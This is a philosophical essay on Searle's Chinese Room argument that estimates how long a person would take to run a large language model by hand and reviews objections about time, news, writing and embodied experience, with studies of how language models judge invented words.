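The estimate is rough because the largest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight for a different family of small models, which would reduce the share to about half a per cent. Either way, the model has to predict most text in some other way. When Morris and colleagues trained their models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. With more text than that, they memorised less of each passage and learned more general patterns.

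Memorising and computing also seem to depend on partly different components of a model's weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) separated the components that matter across many texts from those that matter for only a few. When they removed the latter from a model with 7 billion weights, it recited much less of its training text and got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but it could still reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given. They conclude that there is a continuum between reciting and reasoning, with arithmetic and factual recall in between.

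People also combine memory with calculation. Šekrst and Skansi describe a child who multiplies 771 by 81. She knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56, but has to work out the rest. A rule book can likewise store some facts and passages and still compute its replies.

Researchers can sometimes observe such a combination directly. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that the model first represented the fact that Dallas is in Texas, then combined it with the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. When they replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Their method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, even for short questions, but this result would be hard to explain if the model had looked up a memorised answer to the whole question.

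## Whether a person could carry out the rules

The weights of Llama-3.1-405B could serve as a rule book, but Searle's story also requires a person who can follow the rules, and doing so might take longer than a lifetime.

### One reply by hand

For each token it reads or writes, the model uses nearly every weight once, multiplying it by another number and adding the product to a running total. These two operations per weight add up to about 8.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need about 25,700 years for each token.

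One second per multiplication is optimistic, because the weights have two or three significant digits and few people can multiply such numbers that quickly, even without having to find the right page among a million volumes. The witness in Turing's sample dialogue took thirty seconds to do one addition.

Suppose the judge's question and the reply have 15 tokens each, or about ten words. The person has to do the calculation for all 30 tokens, although he can keep his earlier results on scratch paper. If the programmers work through the persona instructions in advance and print the results in the book, the exchange takes about 770,000 years. A conversation of 22 such messages, or 11 exchanges, takes about 8.5 million years.

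A smaller rule book would be quicker to use. Someone who worked eight hours a day for fifty years could do about 500 million operations. That is enough for one exchange with a model of about 9 million weights, 46,000 times smaller than Llama. Nobody has shown that such a small model can pass a serious Turing test. A person could follow ELIZA's rules in minutes, but judges usually recognise ELIZA as a machine. An undiscovered program may converse well with far less arithmetic, since nobody has proved otherwise.

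Simulating a brain would take even longer. In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) cites the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. At one operation per second, a person would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of brain activity.

### More clerks

Several people could share the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov in which 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese. The same students would need about 18 years to produce each token if they ran Llama.

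Adding clerks helps because most of the multiplications within a layer don't depend on each other. But the clerks must finish one layer before starting the next. To calculate each number in a new list, they must multiply 16,384 pairs of numbers and add up the products. Even if 16,384 clerks do the multiplications in the same second, adding the products two at a time takes another 14 seconds, because 16,384 is 2¹⁴. Each of the 126 layers has at least four such stages, one after another. A token therefore takes at least 126 × 4 × 15 = 7,560 seconds, or just over two hours, however many clerks there are.

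The table assumes that each clerk does one operation per second, never makes a mistake and passes on results instantly.

| Workers | One token | Ten-word question and ten-word reply |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 25,700 years | 770,000 years |
| 1,400 students | 18 years | 550 years |
| A million clerks | 9 days | 9 months |
| Everyone on Earth | 2 hours | More than a day |

In Searle's Chinese gym, people stand in for the parts of a brain-like network. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, count about 10¹¹ neurons in the brain, with more than a thousand connections each. A gym that copied a whole brain, with one person per connection, would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths.

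The person could solve the problem with an electronic computer by typing in the Chinese characters, waiting a few seconds and copying out the reply. But then the computer would be following the rules, and the person would only be carrying messages.

### Learning the book by heart

In Searle's answer to the systems reply, the person memorises the rule book and does all the calculations in his head. In a 1982 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, Searle supposed that this person has "a super memory and a super intelligence". An ordinary memory would be far too small. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult remembers roughly 10⁹ bits from a lifetime of experience. Llama's weights contain about 6,500 times as much, or 6.5 × 10¹² bits. Storing the weights less precisely could make the book several times smaller, but it would still be more than a thousand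 times too large for a person to remember.

The brain may have enough physical capacity. If it has 10¹⁴ connections, the Churchlands' figure, and each stored one bit, it could hold about fifteen copies of the weights. But people need those connections for everything else they know and do, and they can't write a chosen number into a chosen connection. So no human being could memorise the book, though doing so may not break any law of physics.

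The calculation would be at least as hard. Most people can repeat back only about seven digits, but in the middle of a layer, the person has to remember a list of 16,384 numbers and a second list of 53,248 that he is calculating from it. He also needs about 258,000 stored numbers for every earlier token, because they are used to calculate later ones. By the end of the ten-word reply, that comes to nearly 8 million.

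The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Dennett made this objection in their commentary on Searle's paper, which they reprinted in *The Mind's I* (1981). They wrote that people find it hard enough to memorise a paragraph, but Searle asks his reader to imagine a man absorbing "millions, if not billions, of pages". Llama's weights would fill about 540 million pages, so their guess was about right.

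### Whether speed and scale matter

Hofstadter and Dennett also thought Searle's picture of the room misleads people about where to look for understanding. A reader who imagines a man with some bits of paper naturally looks for understanding in the man and finds none. They argued that a reader who instead imagines billions of symbols will see that nearly all the understanding must be in the symbols. Dennett later suggested replacing the "bits of paper" with the Library of Congress and its staff.

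Searle replied that he had always assumed the program would take up a great deal of paper, and that the amount makes no difference. He argued that the man has no way to attach meanings to the Chinese symbols, and neither does a system as big as the Library of Congress. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that size alone produces understanding. But it doesn't show that the whole system has no way to attach meanings, the claim that defenders of the systems reply dispute.

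An example from the philosopher John Haugeland tests Searle's view more directly. A woman's neurons can no longer pass signals to each other, so a tiny, extremely fast demon does it for them. Searle accepted that she still thinks, because her neurons have "the right causal powers" and only need the demon's help. Hofstadter and Dennett enlarge her brain to the size of the Earth and slow the demon down to human speed. If speed and size are irrelevant, she should still think, although the demon understands none of her thoughts. So the ignorance of whoever does the work isn't enough to prove that nothing understands. Searle can answer that the woman has neurons and the room has only symbols, but then his argument depends on that difference instead of the man's ignorance.

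The Churchlands' luminous room is a thought experiment about speed. They imagine someone in the 1860s trying to refute James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man in a dark room waves a magnet up and down, which according to the theory produces electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves can't be light. But the man is moving the magnet too slowly to produce visible light, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The Churchlands conclude that Searle's room may likewise seem to contain no understanding even if symbol manipulation can produce it.

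The comparison is about right in scale. Someone who speaks four tokens per second is about 3 × 10¹² times as fast as a person working through Llama by hand. Nobody has experienced a conversation slowed down that much, so intuitions about one are weak evidence. But this doesn't show that the room understands. The Churchlands also think it doesn't understand, and object only to how Searle argues for that conclusion.

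Searle answered that the analogy fails because physics explains how electromagnetic waves cause light, whereas formal symbols have no causal powers beyond producing the next step of the program. This answer works against strong AI as Searle defines it, because on that view only the program matters. A slow machine and a fast one can run the same program, and if the program is enough for understanding, both understand. Defenders of strong AI therefore can't appeal to the machine's physical speed.

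Searle's reply is weaker as a defence of the thought experiment. He considers it a logical truth that formal symbols are not the same as mental contents. If so, he doesn't need the room to prove it, but if he needs it to persuade people, it matters whether they can trust their intuitions about something so slow. Searle adds that the man could interpret the Chinese symbols as chess moves or stock-market predictions, so nothing makes their meaning specifically Chinese. That is easy to imagine with a handful of symbols, but it is much harder to find a chess interpretation that keeps working through thousands of unpredictable questions and answers, unless the interpreter constructs a new code after each one. Hofstadter and Dennett make a similar point about people who claim to find minds in car engines.

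A defender of strong AI can accept that the slow room understands. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that even extreme slowness doesn't rule out thought or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if humans met aliens who thought a thousand times faster, it wouldn't follow that humans don't understand their own languages.

Dennett instead makes speed part of what it takes to have a mind. He compares two machines running the same program, one of them a million times slower. Only the fast one can guide a body safely through the world, so he thinks we could call it a mind and deny that the slow one is. Speed matters to him because the machine has to keep up with its surroundings, not because speed has some mysterious effect of its own. The slow machine would therefore do just as well in a world slowed down by the same factor.

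That qualification weakens Dennett's argument against the Chinese Room. A robot must get out of the way of a falling rock, but the person in the room only has to answer written questions. If the judge were willing to wait long enough, the person's slowness wouldn't matter, as in the slower world Dennett describes. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle complained that Dennett had turned an argument about meaning into one about consciousness, and had assumed that whatever behaves as if it has a mind must have one. Dennett does judge minds by what they can do, so the two men start from different ideas of what a mind is.

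### Can the person run every program?

Searle says the person in the room can be given any formal program. One might defend this with the Church–Turing thesis, which says, roughly, that a person with a pencil and unlimited paper can compute anything that a step-by-step method can. Sprevak (2007) argues in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability* that Searle relies on this thesis, but that even if it is true, it doesn't follow that the room can run every program, and Sprevak thinks it can't.

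Two different programs can produce the same result. To put a list of names in alphabetical order, one program might keep swapping neighbouring names until they are all in place, while another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. In the same way, a person might produce the same replies as a computer without running the computer's program. If understanding comes from a program that the room can't run, we can't conclude anything about that program from the person's failure to understand Chinese. Sprevak therefore agrees with Searle that nothing in the room understands, but concludes that understanding could still consist in running a program.

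A natural reply to Sprevak's argument is that the person could imitate the computer step by step and run the program on that imitation. Hofstadter and Dennett note that one computer can imitate another so exactly that its users notice no difference except in speed. People usually say that an old video game really runs on a new computer that imitates the old console. Sprevak's argument therefore needs a stricter idea of what counts as running the same program. That idea might require, for example, that many steps happen at the same moment, which a person working alone could not do.

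Filipović (2017) argues in *Chinese room and program identity* that Sprevak has to give up part of his criticism or combine it with one of the usual replies to Searle. That seems likely if the stricter idea depends on parallel processing, because Sprevak would then need a reason to think parallel processing matters for understanding. The Churchlands already offer one by arguing that brain-like machines escape Searle's argument.

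The philosopher Jerry Fodor went further in 1991, arguing that one symbol has to cause the next directly, so a set-up with a man in between is not running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism of his argument, since it implies that the man fails to carry out the program precisely because he sets out to do so.

None of this affects whether the room could exist. The room only has to reply like a native speaker, and the person can make it do that by following any program that produces such replies.

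### Timed tests

The hand-worked room would fail any Turing test with a time limit, because the judge would get no reply in time. A test without a limit would be impractical, because the judge would have to wait 770,000 years. If everyone on Earth did the arithmetic, the room might complete a test by post, provided that the organisers delayed the human competitor's letters equally.

The replies would be as good as the computer's. A judge who saw only the finished transcript, without timestamps, would have no more reason to suspect a machine than if Llama had written it. This is close to Searle's claim that nobody "just looking at my answers" could tell that he spoke no Chinese.

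It is legitimate to ignore time for some purposes, as mathematicians do when they discuss what a Turing machine can compute. The hand calculation is also finite, and the Sun should last about another five billion years, long enough to work through nearly 600 conversations of 22 messages. A hand-worked room is physically possible as long as new people keep taking over the work. Ignoring time doesn't make Block's table possible, because the table needs more matter than the universe contains.

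Searle asks readers to imagine being the man who gives all the answers and still understands nothing. Having people take over from one another changes that story, because no one person would ever answer a question. If each person worked for fifty years without a break, it would take more than 500 of them, working in turn, to produce a single token, so no one would write even a whole word.

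## Questions that symbols alone may not answer

Even with a complete rule book and unlimited time, the person in the room can send back only what he can work out from the book and the incoming slips. Several critics argue that no rule book could therefore enable him to answer certain questions that any Chinese speaker can, such as those about the time of day, recent events, the appearance of the writing, and the experience of having a human body.

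### "What is the time?"

In *A note on the Chinese Room* (1993), Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the room is impossible because the man could not correctly answer "What is the time?", an ability every genuine speaker of Chinese must have. He considers several ways of giving the room this ability and concludes that with any of them the room would understand. If he is right, no room can both lack understanding and pass for a native speaker, so Searle's argument fails.

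Ben-Yami is right that a fixed rule book can't reliably answer "What time is it?" if its reader has only the conversation to go on. Suppose one judge opens with this question at nine in the morning and another at four in the afternoon. The two slips look the same, so the rules lead to the same reply, which can't be right both times. Rolling dice would vary the reply but make it right only by luck. This applies to both lookup tables and rule books that compute replies, whatever their size.

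But the room only has to reply as a native speaker would, and a native speaker in a windowless room with no clock would say that he didn't know. The book can contain that answer too. That answer won't always work, because people without a clock still have a rough sense of how much time has passed. If the judge takes a two-hour lunch break and then asks whether she was away for long, a person would know that she was. The room could use rules that estimate time from the number and length of the messages, but a break with no messages wouldn't change the estimate.

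A time stamp solves both problems. Someone outside prints the time in Chinese characters on every slip, and a rule tells the man to copy those characters into his reply whenever the slip contains a certain string. The time he gives is as accurate as the clock used for the stamps. The room is still purely symbolic, because he recognizes these characters by shape, as he does all the others.

The stamp would not obviously make the room understand. A ticket machine in a car park prints the correct time, and nobody thinks it understands what time is. A defender of Ben-Yami could reply that the stamp connects some of the room's symbols to what they stand for, and that words get their meanings from such connections. When critics put the room inside a robot with a camera, Searle answered that the man just receives more squiggles, and he would say the same about the stamp. Ben-Yami's conclusion therefore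 depends on a theory of meaning that Searle rejects.

The conclusion is more plausible if the man uses his own watch. He would need an English rule for reading the watch and copying the characters listed beside that hour. He would soon realise that he was being asked for the time, and would then have learned a little Chinese. With the stamp, he has no indication that the characters stand for a time.

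### News and a changing language

Block considered a similar objection to his table of conversations. If the programmers finished the table last year, the machine would have no sensible opinion about the latest events in the Middle East. He replied that a system can be intelligent without knowing the news. The programmers could make the machine imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years, or they could reprogram it periodically, which would be much harder.

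Crusoe is a good answer for Block's purposes but a risky character to play against a human competitor, since a judge who mentioned last week's election would probably pick the witness who had heard of it. A table would be much harder to update with news than a computing rule book. News can come up at any point in a conversation, so the table's writers would have to change entries on an astronomical number of branches. The writers of a computing rule book could put a page of news at the start of the conversation, and the person would process it like any other text. Jones and Bergen did much the same when they included recent news in their instructions to the language models.

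Languages also change, a problem the sociologist Harry Collins raised in the slides for a 2016 talk. He complained that people merely assume the room would pass a Turing test. He thinks a single question, such as "What is your favourite colour?", is enough to make Searle's point that an intelligent-looking answer doesn't prove understanding. But in an indefinitely long conversation, the room's lookup table is "frozen", so its language does not evolve with that of the society outside.

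A fixed book lacks new words that the judge expects everyone to know already. This would hardly matter in a test that lasted an afternoon. A Chinese speaker who emigrated twenty-five years ago may sound old-fashioned, but she is still a native speaker. The room can also use a new word once the judge explains it, because the rules can take account of everything said so far. Over decades, though, the missing words would become obvious. The problem would be much worse for one person working through Llama's weights by hand, because the judge's language would have disappeared long before the first reply arrived.

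Collins then asked whether the room could keep up if it were connected to the internet and continually scanned what people wrote. He thought it still wouldn't be equivalent to a member of society. People learn whom to trust by getting to know specialists personally, he argued, whereas a search engine ranks pages by popularity, a standard by which popular anti-vaccine websites would count as knowledge.

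Collins (2024) changed the emphasis of his criticism in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*. He accepts that neural networks can learn from a changing society, because nobody has to write the new rules for them. But he denies that this amounts to growing up in one, because children learn the difference between truth and lies in their families, and a language model has no such childhood. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had the wrong title and date, one didn't seem to exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people.

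This is a good reason to be careful about relying on chatbots, but a weaker reason to think the room would fail. A judge can't check what a stranger says about his own life, and the person in the room can follow rules for pleading ignorance about most other things. Collins originally objected that the rule book would go out of date, but in practice the programmers can issue new editions.

### How the writing looks

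In *The Chinese Room*, the cognitive scientist Robert French (2000) imagines a judge who asks a question about the appearance of the writing itself. The judge's slip reads, "Would the last character of this sentence embarrass a very shy young woman?", and its last character is drawn to look like a penis while remaining readable. Anyone who reads Chinese can answer at once. French argues that the room would need rules for every legible distortion of every character, of which there are infinitely many.

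Only finitely many pictures matter, because nobody can see arbitrarily small differences. Block used this idea to extend his machine from typing to vision. He imagined Martians whose eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, so they can see only a finite number of different things in a given time. Even a coarse picture of one character, 100 dots by 100, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, which is too many to list in a table. With a computing rule book, the person can instead do arithmetic on the dots, as image-recognition programs do.

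The question also goes beyond an ordinary Turing test, since Turing had the players type their messages so that handwriting wouldn't matter. When a judge types a character today, her computer sends a code number and the receiving computer draws the character in its own font, so any distortion she intended is lost. French expected someone to suggest allowing only standard fonts, and replied that Chinese has hundreds or thousands of fonts and nobody can say which are standard. But a code number has no font, so this reply doesn't work against a typed test.

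It does work against Searle's original story, in which the slips are paper. There the man could see the drawing himself, and a rule in English might require him to judge whether the last squiggle looks rude. He would answer correctly, but the rule would no longer be purely formal, because he would have to use his own understanding of pictures and would also find out what the question was about.

French's other visual example still works when the question is typed. He asks whether an O or an X would be easier to distort into the shape of a cloud. Most people say O, although real clouds are neither flat nor round. He doubts that any theory of weather or database of cloud shapes would help the room answer. He suggests it might be able to if it had grown up drawing roundish clouds in kindergarten.

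But people often write about the shapes of letters and drawings. English speakers talk about T-junctions, U-turns and mouths that form an O, and children learn from drawing books to make clouds out of curves. A reader who had never seen a letter could work out from such remarks that the O is round and the X is not. Chinese texts contain similar clues, such as the usual word for a crossroads, which means roughly "ten-character intersection" because the character for ten is a cross.

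Language models do have blind spots here, including some with Chinese. A model's tokens need not match the parts of the writing that a reader sees. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier finding that models overrate the similarity of the characters for "camel" and "tailbone". The two share their first token, but a reader sees the component for "horse" in one and "bone" in the other. A judge who asked about the parts of characters might expose such a model. The programmers could add a dictionary of components to the book, which would help with those questions but not with other visual ones.

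### Flugly, dry leaves and cola

French's best-known questions depend on a lifetime of experience. He calls them subcognitive because people answer them from unconscious associations. Some ask whether the invented name "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear, an accountant in a W. C. Fields comedy or a glamorous film star, or whether "blutch" or "farfaletta" is the prettier word. Others ask people to rate purses as weapons or dry leaves as hiding places. Anyone who grew up where trees shed their leaves in autumn knows that a person can hide in a big pile of them, though dictionary definitions of leaves don't mention it.

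Other questions concern bodily sensations. French asks whether holding a gulp of Coca-Cola in your mouth feels more like pins and needles in your foot or cold water poured on your head. He reports that people overwhelmingly choose pins and needles. He also has readers press their palms together, fold down their middle fingers until the knuckles touch, and see what happens when they try to move each of the other pairs of fingers.

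The judge first asks a sample of ordinary people a long list of these questions and records the range of their answers. In the test, she asks both witnesses the same questions and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the average. French reverses the languages in Searle's example, so Wu, a man who knows no English, sits in an English Room and receives questions from Sue. French thinks Wu would fail because nobody could write rules for infinitely many such questions, and because only something that had lived as people do, in a similar body, would give similar answers. He says a robot with eyes on its knees would have strange associations with praying in church or falling off a bicycle.

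A finite set of rules can answer infinitely many questions, as Levesque's pamphlet for addition shows. French himself says that people's reactions to invented words are not random and that he can predict them on average. If these reactions follow regular patterns, a rule book might use the patterns without listing every word. It is unclear whether anyone can find the patterns without living a human life.

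The computer scientist Peter Turney tried to find them in text. *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) used the search engine AltaVista, which then covered about 350 million English web pages. For the film star, Turney took all the pages containing "actress" and "glamorous", and counted those on which a word beginning with "Flu" appeared within ten words of "actress". He found 1 such page out of 12,216. Similar searches found 4 out of 21,682 for the accountant and 421 out of 508,833 for the teddy bear. He converted these proportions to a scale from 1 to 10, which gave the film star 1, the accountant 2 and the bear 10. French had put them in the same order, but rated the accountant higher than 2.

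The method also rated coconut shells as better musical instruments than radios, and radios as better than banana peels. It was less convincing on smells. Freshly baked bread and newly cut grass both scored 10, but the score for grass came from a single page. No page linked a wet bath towel or a hospital corridor with "nice" or "bad", so both got 5, the default Turney had chosen.

The numbers are small, and the only page that linked "Flu" with a glamorous actress was about milk and matched on the word "Fluid". Turney designed the searches himself, although he allowed himself only one attempt at each question, and he checked the answers only with an informal survey. Even so, his results make it hard to argue that text contains no information of this kind. The teddy bear probably did well because of "fluffy", which is also one of French's explanations for why the name suits it.

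### Invented words and language models

Nobody seems to have published a test of large language models on French's list, but researchers have tried similar questions. In *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters*, Zhao (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rate 8,714 invented words on nine qualities, such as size, brightness, speed and pleasantness. The words came in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "brev" and "brov". The models tended to rate words with an i as small, bright, fast and light, and words with an o as large, dark and heavy.

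Zhao then showed such pairs to people and asked, for example, which word sounded bigger. On 54 pairs for which the models had given clear and consistent ratings, 93 English speakers chose the word the models predicted 85.3 per cent of the time. On pairs drawn at random to cover all 220 letter contrasts, 688 people did so 65.7 per cent of the time. But individuals vary and French's test uses averages, so the majority choice matters too. Most participants chose the predicted word on 378 of the 440 random pairs, or 86 per cent. The models did worst on temperature, where their predictions were little or no better than chance.

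The results also held for Chinese speakers. In two further experiments, people heard the invented words without seeing them. Mandarin speakers typically chose the predicted word about 77 per cent of the time on selected pairs and 69 per cent on 40 mostly random ones. *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) had a model invent words for given meanings, and speakers of various languages could partly understand them.

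Zhao tested models trained on images as well as text, so her experiment doesn't prove that text alone is enough. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that it is, although language models did worse in their study. They used two 50-item tasks that earlier researchers had given to 120 Italian speakers, 60 per task. In one, people saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, was closer in meaning. In the other, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones.

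Chen and colleagues compared the people's choices with those of five language models and fastText, a much simpler program that learns only from text and represents each word by the short letter sequences in it. The table shows how often each agreed with an individual person. For the language models, it gives the range across two sets of instructions.

| Program | Choosing between invented words (%) | Choosing between real words (%) |
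|---|---|---|
| fastText | 66 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 50–54 | 56–60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52–54 | 56–59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49–53 | 56–58 |
| o4-mini | 54–56 | 58–59 |
| Minerva-7B (trained largely on Italian) | 55–59 | 44–51 |

These scores look poor, given that guessing would produce 50 per cent, partly because people often disagreed with each other. Their answers to a typical item split about 70 to 30, so two people chosen at random would agree only about 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. The four general-purpose models did about as well as another person would have when the options were real words, but they did worse when both options were invented, and none of their scores on those items was significantly better than chance.

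A judge could use that weakness to identify the machine. If a person sides with the majority 70 per cent of the time and a machine only guesses, about thirty such questions would give her 95 per cent reliability. A persona had doubled GPT-4.5's score in Jones and Bergen's trials, but telling the models to answer as native Italian speakers with a native speaker's intuition made no significant difference on these questions, apparently because a change of style doesn't supply the associations.

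Chen and colleagues suggest that tokens may be part of the cause. GPT-4o splits the invented word *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, which keeps a real Italian ending that means "little". It splits *silargloipe* into four meaningless fragments. If they are right, the problem is how these models divide up words, not their lack of a body. FastText has no body either, and it agreed with people more often than they would have agreed with each other. The comparison favours fastText, because the earlier researchers had used it to choose the items. All five language models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

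The fastText result also shows a flaw in French's procedure. He tells the judge to pick the witness whose answers are closer to the average, but individuals usually differ from the average in many ways, so a machine that always gave the most popular answer would beat nearly every human competitor. A careful judge would also have to suspect a witness who was too typical.

### Experience and records of experience

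French may mean that a witness must have had the relevant experiences to answer his questions. A weaker claim is that somebody must have had them and left a record the witness can use. People often rely on what others report, so someone who has never tasted cola can still answer French's question if friends have told him that fizzy drinks prickle. Turney similarly argues that computers can draw secondhand on the experiences of a great many people by searching the web.

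The stronger claim can't be true as a matter of logic, because every answer is a string of symbols that a book could contain. French asks the better question of how the right answers could have got into the room. He considers whether a robot could have lived among people and produced the rules from its own experience, but objects that building such a robot would be as hard as building a machine to pass the Turing test. In saying this, he concedes that the room itself need not have experienced anything. The robot isn't necessary either, since billions of people have already had the experiences and many have written about them. Meta trained Llama on writing of that kind.

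Collins has long argued that people can learn a great deal in this way. Collins (2012, *Language as a repository of tacit knowledge*) points out that societies depend on a division of labour, which requires people to understand work they don't do themselves. His slides give the example of Madeleine, a woman who had never fed herself or used a toilet unaided but spoke eloquently and was very well read. He concludes that someone needs only a minimal body to take part in a society's language. Madeleine's case counts against French's suggestion that a successful machine would need hands like ours. But she could taste and feel, and she grew up among people who talked to her, so her case doesn't show that a witness needs no body at all.

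Records have gaps, too. The language model that played a rock climber in the earlier Finnish test could not talk convincingly about fear. It is hard to tell whether climbers rarely write about fear well enough or the model made poor use of what they wrote.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has a more general reason to doubt that text is enough. He compares the room to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem. He proposes connecting some symbols directly to the world through the ability to see, handle and sort the things they name. He distinguishes Turing's text-only test, which he calls the pen-pal version, from a "Total Turing Test" in which a robot must also act as people do. He predicts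 that only a system that could pass the robotic test could pass the pen-pal version.

That prediction is separate from Harnad's claim about meaning, since a room might use all its symbols correctly even if none of them meant anything to it. Llama's results are strong evidence against the prediction for short tests. Llama had no camera or hands, yet judges in Jones and Bergen's trials picked it as the human about as often as they picked the real person. But Harnad's pen pals write to each other for a lifetime, and no machine has passed a test that long.

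Harnad has since acknowledged that ChatGPT can do far more with words than he had expected. In a 2024 paper, he still denies that it understands anything, because it has no direct connection between words and the things they refer to. He suggests that it benefits from constraints within language that become apparent only in enormous amounts of text. The people who wrote the text had grounded their words in experience, and a model can use this indirectly.

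Records can't supply facts about the present, such as the time or the shape of a character the judge has just drawn. The room needs new input for those, although that input can consist of symbols. Records also give limited help with sensations that nobody has described. A Chinese rule book could easily connect a foot that has gone to sleep with the tingle of Sichuan pepper, because the word *má* describes both. It would be harder to predict the result of a new experiment like French's exercise with the folded fingers. The result might be derived by rules from a description of the tendons in the hand, but a judge could keep inventing stranger positions. The man in the room could try each position in a few seconds if he could read the instructions.

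## What Searle's argument needs from the room

Suppose that some rule book copes with questions like French's, and with all the others, well enough for the room to pass. Searle's argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some program would enable the room to reply in Chinese as well as a native speaker.
2. A person could carry out that program without understanding Chinese.
3. If the person doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does either.
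4. Therefore, running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. The kind of possibility the premises require depends on what defenders of strong AI claim. Searle asked whether anything could understand "solely in virtue of being a computer with the right sort of program". If defenders answer yes, they are claiming that whatever runs the right program understands, even in a universe with different laws of nature, and one logically possible exception would refute that claim. The first two premises then only have to describe something logically possible, so Searle can give the person in the room a superhuman memory and millions of years to work.

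Strong AI also has a more modest version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon and Eisenstadt argued in 2002 that Searle had refuted only "logical strong AI", the thesis that a program that passes the Turing test necessarily understands. They defended "empirical strong AI", the thesis that it is possible to program a computer that meets the ordinary criteria for understanding. An exception in a universe with different laws would not refute this thesis, just as water boiling at 50 degrees there would not refute a claim about real kettles. To work against the modest version, Searle's argument therefore needs both the program and the person to be physically possible. It doesn't need the room to be practical to build against either version, because nobody has to build it.

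The third premise is more difficult. Searle could weaken it to say only that a room without any understanding is logically possible. But defenders of logical strong AI deny that, so he needs to give them a reason to believe it, and the reason he gives is that the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese.

Searle also needs his argument to work for every program. Strong AI is a claim about the right program, and a room that runs the wrong one doesn't refute it, so it matters that he allows the person any program.

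### French's case for stopping at the first premise

French thinks Searle's argument should be stopped at its first premise. If someone begins an argument by assuming that cows are as big as the moon, he writes, a listener can fairly interrupt, because any conclusion would rest on an absurdity. But it would be ridiculous to interrupt someone who assumes a thirty-hour working week, although that is also false. French gives no general rule for telling such cases apart. He says only that logical possibility may not be enough when an argument is meant to establish truths about the real world, especially if the assumption conflicts with the laws of nature. He puts the Chinese Room in the same category as the moon-sized cows because he thinks no set of symbolic rules could answer his subcognitive questions.

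Others shared his pessimism at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the computer scientist Robert Damper, who wrote in 2001 that a program able to pass the Turing test was so far beyond existing technology "as to amount to science fiction". Language models have since passed 15-minute tests with ordinary judges, so the assumption that a program could pass now looks plausible for conversations of that length. French could still be right about a test made up of his questions.

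French also admits that an impossible room would support Searle in one respect. If no set of rules could make the room pass the Turing Test, traditional symbolic AI cannot produce human-like intelligence, and French finds it ironic that Searle and his critics would agree on this. But French's reason is that symbolic programs would fail to behave like people, whereas Searle held that a program could behave perfectly and still understand nothing. French's result would also count against "weak AI", the use of computers to simulate and study the mind, to which Searle had no objection. And it would not be a reason to deny understanding to a machine that did pass, such as a robot that had lived among people.

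### Granting the opponents' hypothesis

Searle's defenders can answer that he borrows the first premise from his opponents without asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reconstructs the argument this way: If strong AI is true, some program for Chinese gives understanding to any system that runs it. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false.

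Searle's argument is a reductio ad absurdum, which assumes a claim in order to show that it leads to a contradiction. The usual proof that there is no largest prime number, for example, assumes that there is one, and the proof works even though that assumption is false. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) also presents Searle's argument as starting from the claim that the mind is a program and ending with its denial.

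Searle's text supports this reading. He introduces the room as a way to test a theory of mind, by imagining that his own mind worked as the theory says all minds do. He is also describing his opponents' assumption when he says that the idea of human understanding as symbol manipulation gets its plausibility from "the supposition that we can construct a program" with a native speaker's inputs and outputs.

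If Searle accepts only for the sake of argument that a program could converse in Chinese, French's objection does little to weaken his argument. Either such a program is possible, and his other premises apply to it, or it is impossible, and proponents of strong AI have no such program to offer.

The second half of this reply assumes that understanding Chinese requires the ability to converse like a native speaker. Schank's group claimed that its programs understood restaurant stories, though they could not have passed a Turing test. Searle can answer that claim with an ordinary room, because the programs existed and a patient person could probably have followed their rules through one short story. Schank later retreated from the claim, and by 2015 he held that no computer can "understand when you tell it something".

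Searle still has to defend his other two premises for whatever program his opponents produce. In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, Damper complains that Searle says nothing about how the program works, including how it stores knowledge of the world or how it would answer "What was the question that I asked just before the last one?" Searle could say that AI researchers should supply these details, since they claim that machines understand. Damper rejects this reply because the only program Searle describes in any detail, Schank's, never had a chance of passing the Turing Test.

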